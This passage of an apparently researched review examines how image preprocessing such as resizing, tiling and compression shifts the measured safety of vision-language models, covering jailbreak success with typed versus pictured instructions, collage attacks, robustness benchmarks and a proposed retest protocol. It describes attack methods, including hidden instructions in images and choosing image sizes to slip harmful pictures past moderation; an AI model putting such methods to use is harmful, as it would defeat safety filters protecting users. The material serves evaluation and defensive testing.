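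Misreading explained little of the difference between typed instructions and instructions shown in a picture in Wang and colleagues' own tests, which covered 16 models and 261,120 responses. Attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time with typed instructions and 40.6% with pictured ones. Excluding misread cases changed the rates to 50.9% and 42.3%. However, GPT-5 identified the misread cases from the models' replies, so a model that refused a request without reading it properly could have been counted as having understood it.

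### When the test software changes the score

Software around a model can also produce a misleading safety score. When Chen and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 collages filled with noise, the attack success rate was zero across all 313 prompts, compared with 32% for collages of unrelated photos. According to their logs, the service had returned an error or an empty reply every time. The test software had replaced these replies with "I'm sorry.", which the judge scored as a failed attack. The zero was therefore a product of the service and the test software, not a measure of how the model would have responded.

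The interceptions changed which pictures looked more dangerous. The service intercepted 42% of the collages with scenes related to the request, but only 4% of those with unrelated photos. The collages with related scenes succeeded less often across all requests (22% against 32%), but more often among requests that reached the model (38% against 33%). Neither comparison is fair, because the requests that got through were not a random sample.

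Test software can also change image size. Chen and colleagues clearly report that they shrank every image to at most 768 pixels on its longer side before giving it to the open models. Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B therefore apply to images no larger than that, although the model accepts much larger ones.

The readability check seems to have left out this step. It lists the text as 318 pixels tall both in the original collage and in the version Qwen received. But a collage 2,120 pixels tall would shrink to 768, reducing the text to about 115 pixels. That is still easy to read, so the conclusion stands, but with small text the same oversight could have made it wrong.

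Outside safety testing, an unexpected change in image size roughly halved a model's accuracy in the microscopy study discussed earlier.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Res-Bench*, measured how accuracy changes with image size. They chose 1,200 questions about images larger than 1,344 pixels on each side and shrank each image to twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. Their main measure of instability adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

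**ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A₁₂ − A₁₁|**

A₁ to A₁₂ are the accuracies at the twelve sizes, and ACE stands for "absolute continuous error". RCE, the relative version, is ACE divided by the average accuracy. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracies and adds up only the drops.

| Model | Accuracy at 112 px | Accuracy at 1,344 px | ACE (points) | Sum of drops (points) |
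|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 59.5% | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 56.7% | 15.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.9% | 57.3% | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 53.8% | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | 40.3% | 55.6% | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 36.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3% | 40.4% | 10.9 | 1.9 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models (Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL) are less robust than tiled ones. The last column doesn't support this well. Most of each model's ACE comes from steady improvement as images get larger, which is what a user would want. MiniCPM-o never got worse with a larger image, yet its ACE is higher than GPT-4o's. Kimi-VL had smaller drops than the tiled LLaVA-OneVision.

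The results show that the effect of image size depends on the task. According to the trend lines in *Res-Bench*, going from 448 to 1,344 pixels adds about 33 points on reading text but less than 2 on questions about the overall scene. Preprocessing is therefore likely to affect a safety test that relies on text in images more than one that shows an obviously violent scene.

Schild and de Melo use two scores so that gains cannot hide losses. The *Area Under the Scaling Curve* (AUSC) covers only the questions a model answered correctly with the original image. If K₁ to K_M are the shares of these answers that stay correct at M enlarged sizes, then

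**AUSC = average of (Kⱼ + Kⱼ₊₁) / 2 over neighbouring sizes**

With shares of 90%, 80% and 60%, the AUSC is (85% + 70%)/2 = 77.5%. The *Prediction Variance Score* (PVS) covers the remaining questions:

**PVS = wrong answers that become correct / all originally wrong answers**

Schild and de Melo tested ten models on 1,000 questions. When they enlarged the images by interpolation, Pixtral-12B had an AUSC of 89% and Qwen3-VL-8B had 68%, although Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate on the original images (63% against 50%). The stability ranking also depends on the score used, since Qwen2-VL-2B is more stable than Qwen3-VL-8B by ACE but less stable by AUSC.

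The PVS ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 across models and kinds of change. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong at first, but it got only 11.4% of all questions wrong in every version. Schild and de Melo infer that many errors come from how the image is encoded, though some of the initially wrong answers must have become correct by luck. They acknowledge that the scores are only meaningful for comparing models on the same questions.

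Averages can hide a few very harmful changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 alterations to images and tested nine models in its main comparison. On MMBench, a benchmark where models need the image to answer well, most of the mild alterations lowered scores by at most one point. The worst alterations lowered them by up to 34 points, and the largest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion. How bad an image looked to a person was a poor guide to how much scores fell. A mild "glass blur" lowered them by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6.

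Saxena and colleagues call a failure severe if a model loses more than a tenth of its normal accuracy. Seven of the 133 alterations caused severe failures in Qwen3-VL-8B. A tester who picked five alterations at random would miss all seven about 76% of the time, so testing the exact settings in use is safer than relying on a few spot checks.

The choice of questions also matters, because a test that models can mostly pass without the image will miss most pipeline failures. Images raised accuracy over text alone by only 12 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 47 on MMBench, and the worst losses on MMMU-Pro were only 6 to 15 points.

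All three benchmarks measure how accurately models answer ordinary questions, not whether they refuse. Many of VLM-RobustBench's alterations also damage the image more than a normal service would. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that this is true of most earlier robustness tests, but they found instability even with changes that preserve the content.

### Objections to pipeline-specific tests

Testing can stay manageable even when there are many possible settings. A service with four image settings, three common image sizes, two compression modes and two filters has 48 combinations, but each deployment uses only a few of them. Retests can also be much smaller than the original evaluation. Chen and colleagues calculate that 830 prompts, each tested in both conditions, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point change in attack success. Running each prompt three times in each condition would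 take about 5,000 requests. Wang and colleagues also provide a smaller version of their benchmark for repeated checks.

Vendors' frequent changes to their preprocessing settings make old results less reliable, but they are also a reason to date each result and record the settings. The main difficulty is that outside testers may not know when something has changed. They can regularly send a fixed set of images and compare the token counts that the service reports. This would reveal many changes to resizing or tiling, but not a new resampling method or compression that the service doesn't include in the count.

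Publishing the preprocessing settings could help attackers. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that people could get harmful images past moderation by using the image sizes at which models fail. But outsiders can already infer parts of a hidden pipeline, and knowing the pipeline helped only a little in one transfer attack. A vendor could record every setting and share the details only with its evaluators. The evaluators could then decide when a retest is needed, although other researchers could not reproduce the result.

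*Testing the worst case would be better.* If a model is safe under every available setting, nobody needs to know which one a user chose. This approach works well when a service offers only a few settings, and the VLM-RobustBench results show why an average is not enough. Testers still have to list the settings they covered, because a vendor may later introduce one that is worse than any they tested.

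The worst preprocessing setting depends on the danger being tested, because higher resolution can make small hidden instructions readable, while lower resolution can hide a weapon or a warning label. Picking the highest of several measurements also exaggerates the risk. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 20% under each of ten settings, and testers measure each with 313 separate prompts. The highest of the ten results will average about 23.5% by chance. Testers should repeat the worst case with new prompts before reporting it.

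### What official guidance and vendors' documents cover

Official guidance supports specifying the preprocessing pipeline only in general terms. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US standards agency NIST recommends that developers test systems under conditions similar to deployment and document the tools they used. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to evaluations that are reproducible and reflect how a model behaves outside the test. Neither document mentions image resizing, tiling or token compression, so a developer could follow both without recording any of them.

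The vendors' technical documents described earlier vary in how much they disclose about image sizes. Meta's advice to match the filter's images to the model's comes closest to the stricter view.

### A minimal protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of the evidence, not an existing standard. It consists of a record of the settings, a set of paired comparisons and a rule for retesting.

| Part of the test | What to record |
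|---|---|
| Test images | width and height, and how the testers built them, including borders, padding and resampling |
| Test software | any resizing before upload, with the library, its version and the method |
| Service | model version, date, image setting, reported token count, and the number of errors and empty replies |
| Open model | patch size, pixel and token limits, tile grid, overview, and any token compression with its budget |
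| Safety filter | whether it was on, and the size of the image it received |
| Scoring | the judge, the number of runs per prompt, and how the testers counted errors |

Most of these details take a minute to record during the test but are hard to reconstruct later. Chen and colleagues could explain the Claude result only because they had kept the individual replies.

The main comparison runs the same harmful requests through the old and new pipelines. Testers should count the requests whose outcome changes, because the same overall success rate can hide new failures that offset old ones. They also have to allow for chance. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemma the same picture twice, the two verdicts differed for 10% to 12% of prompts. Running the old pipeline twice gives a baseline:

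**excess changes = changes between old and new pipeline − changes between two runs of the old pipeline**

If 17% of outcomes change with the new pipeline and 11% change when the old one runs again, the excess over run-to-run variation is 6 percentage points. Lin and colleagues used the same approach to measure the effect of switching tile grids. Testers should also report changes from refusal to compliance separately, since these are the new safety failures.

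Three further checks make the result easier to interpret:

- A separate, harmless prompt asks the model to transcribe or describe the content that matters under each pipeline. This shows whether a refusal could have been due to unreadable text.
- The same requests go to the model without an image and with a harmless one. With one collage attack, GPT-4o complied with 28% of the requests, compared with 1% without an image and none with a harmless picture.
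- The test images include small text, large hidden shapes and sizes just above and below the service's limits, because these are the cases in which a small change in the pipeline matters most.

Evaluators should retest when the model or the filter receives a different image or different tokens from the same input. This can result from new size limits, tile grids, resampling methods or compression settings, or from a library update that changes the pixels. Developers who can inspect the pipeline can check for such changes with little effort by using a fixed set of reference images in many sizes. If the pixels and tokens that reach the model are identical before and after a software update, the old safety result still applies as far as preprocessing is concerned. Outsiders have to rely on token counts and announcements, so they should also repeat a small test at regular intervals.

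If none of the 830 requests in a retest changes from refusal to compliance, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million similar requests. A service that handles many attacks would need a larger test to rule out rare failures.
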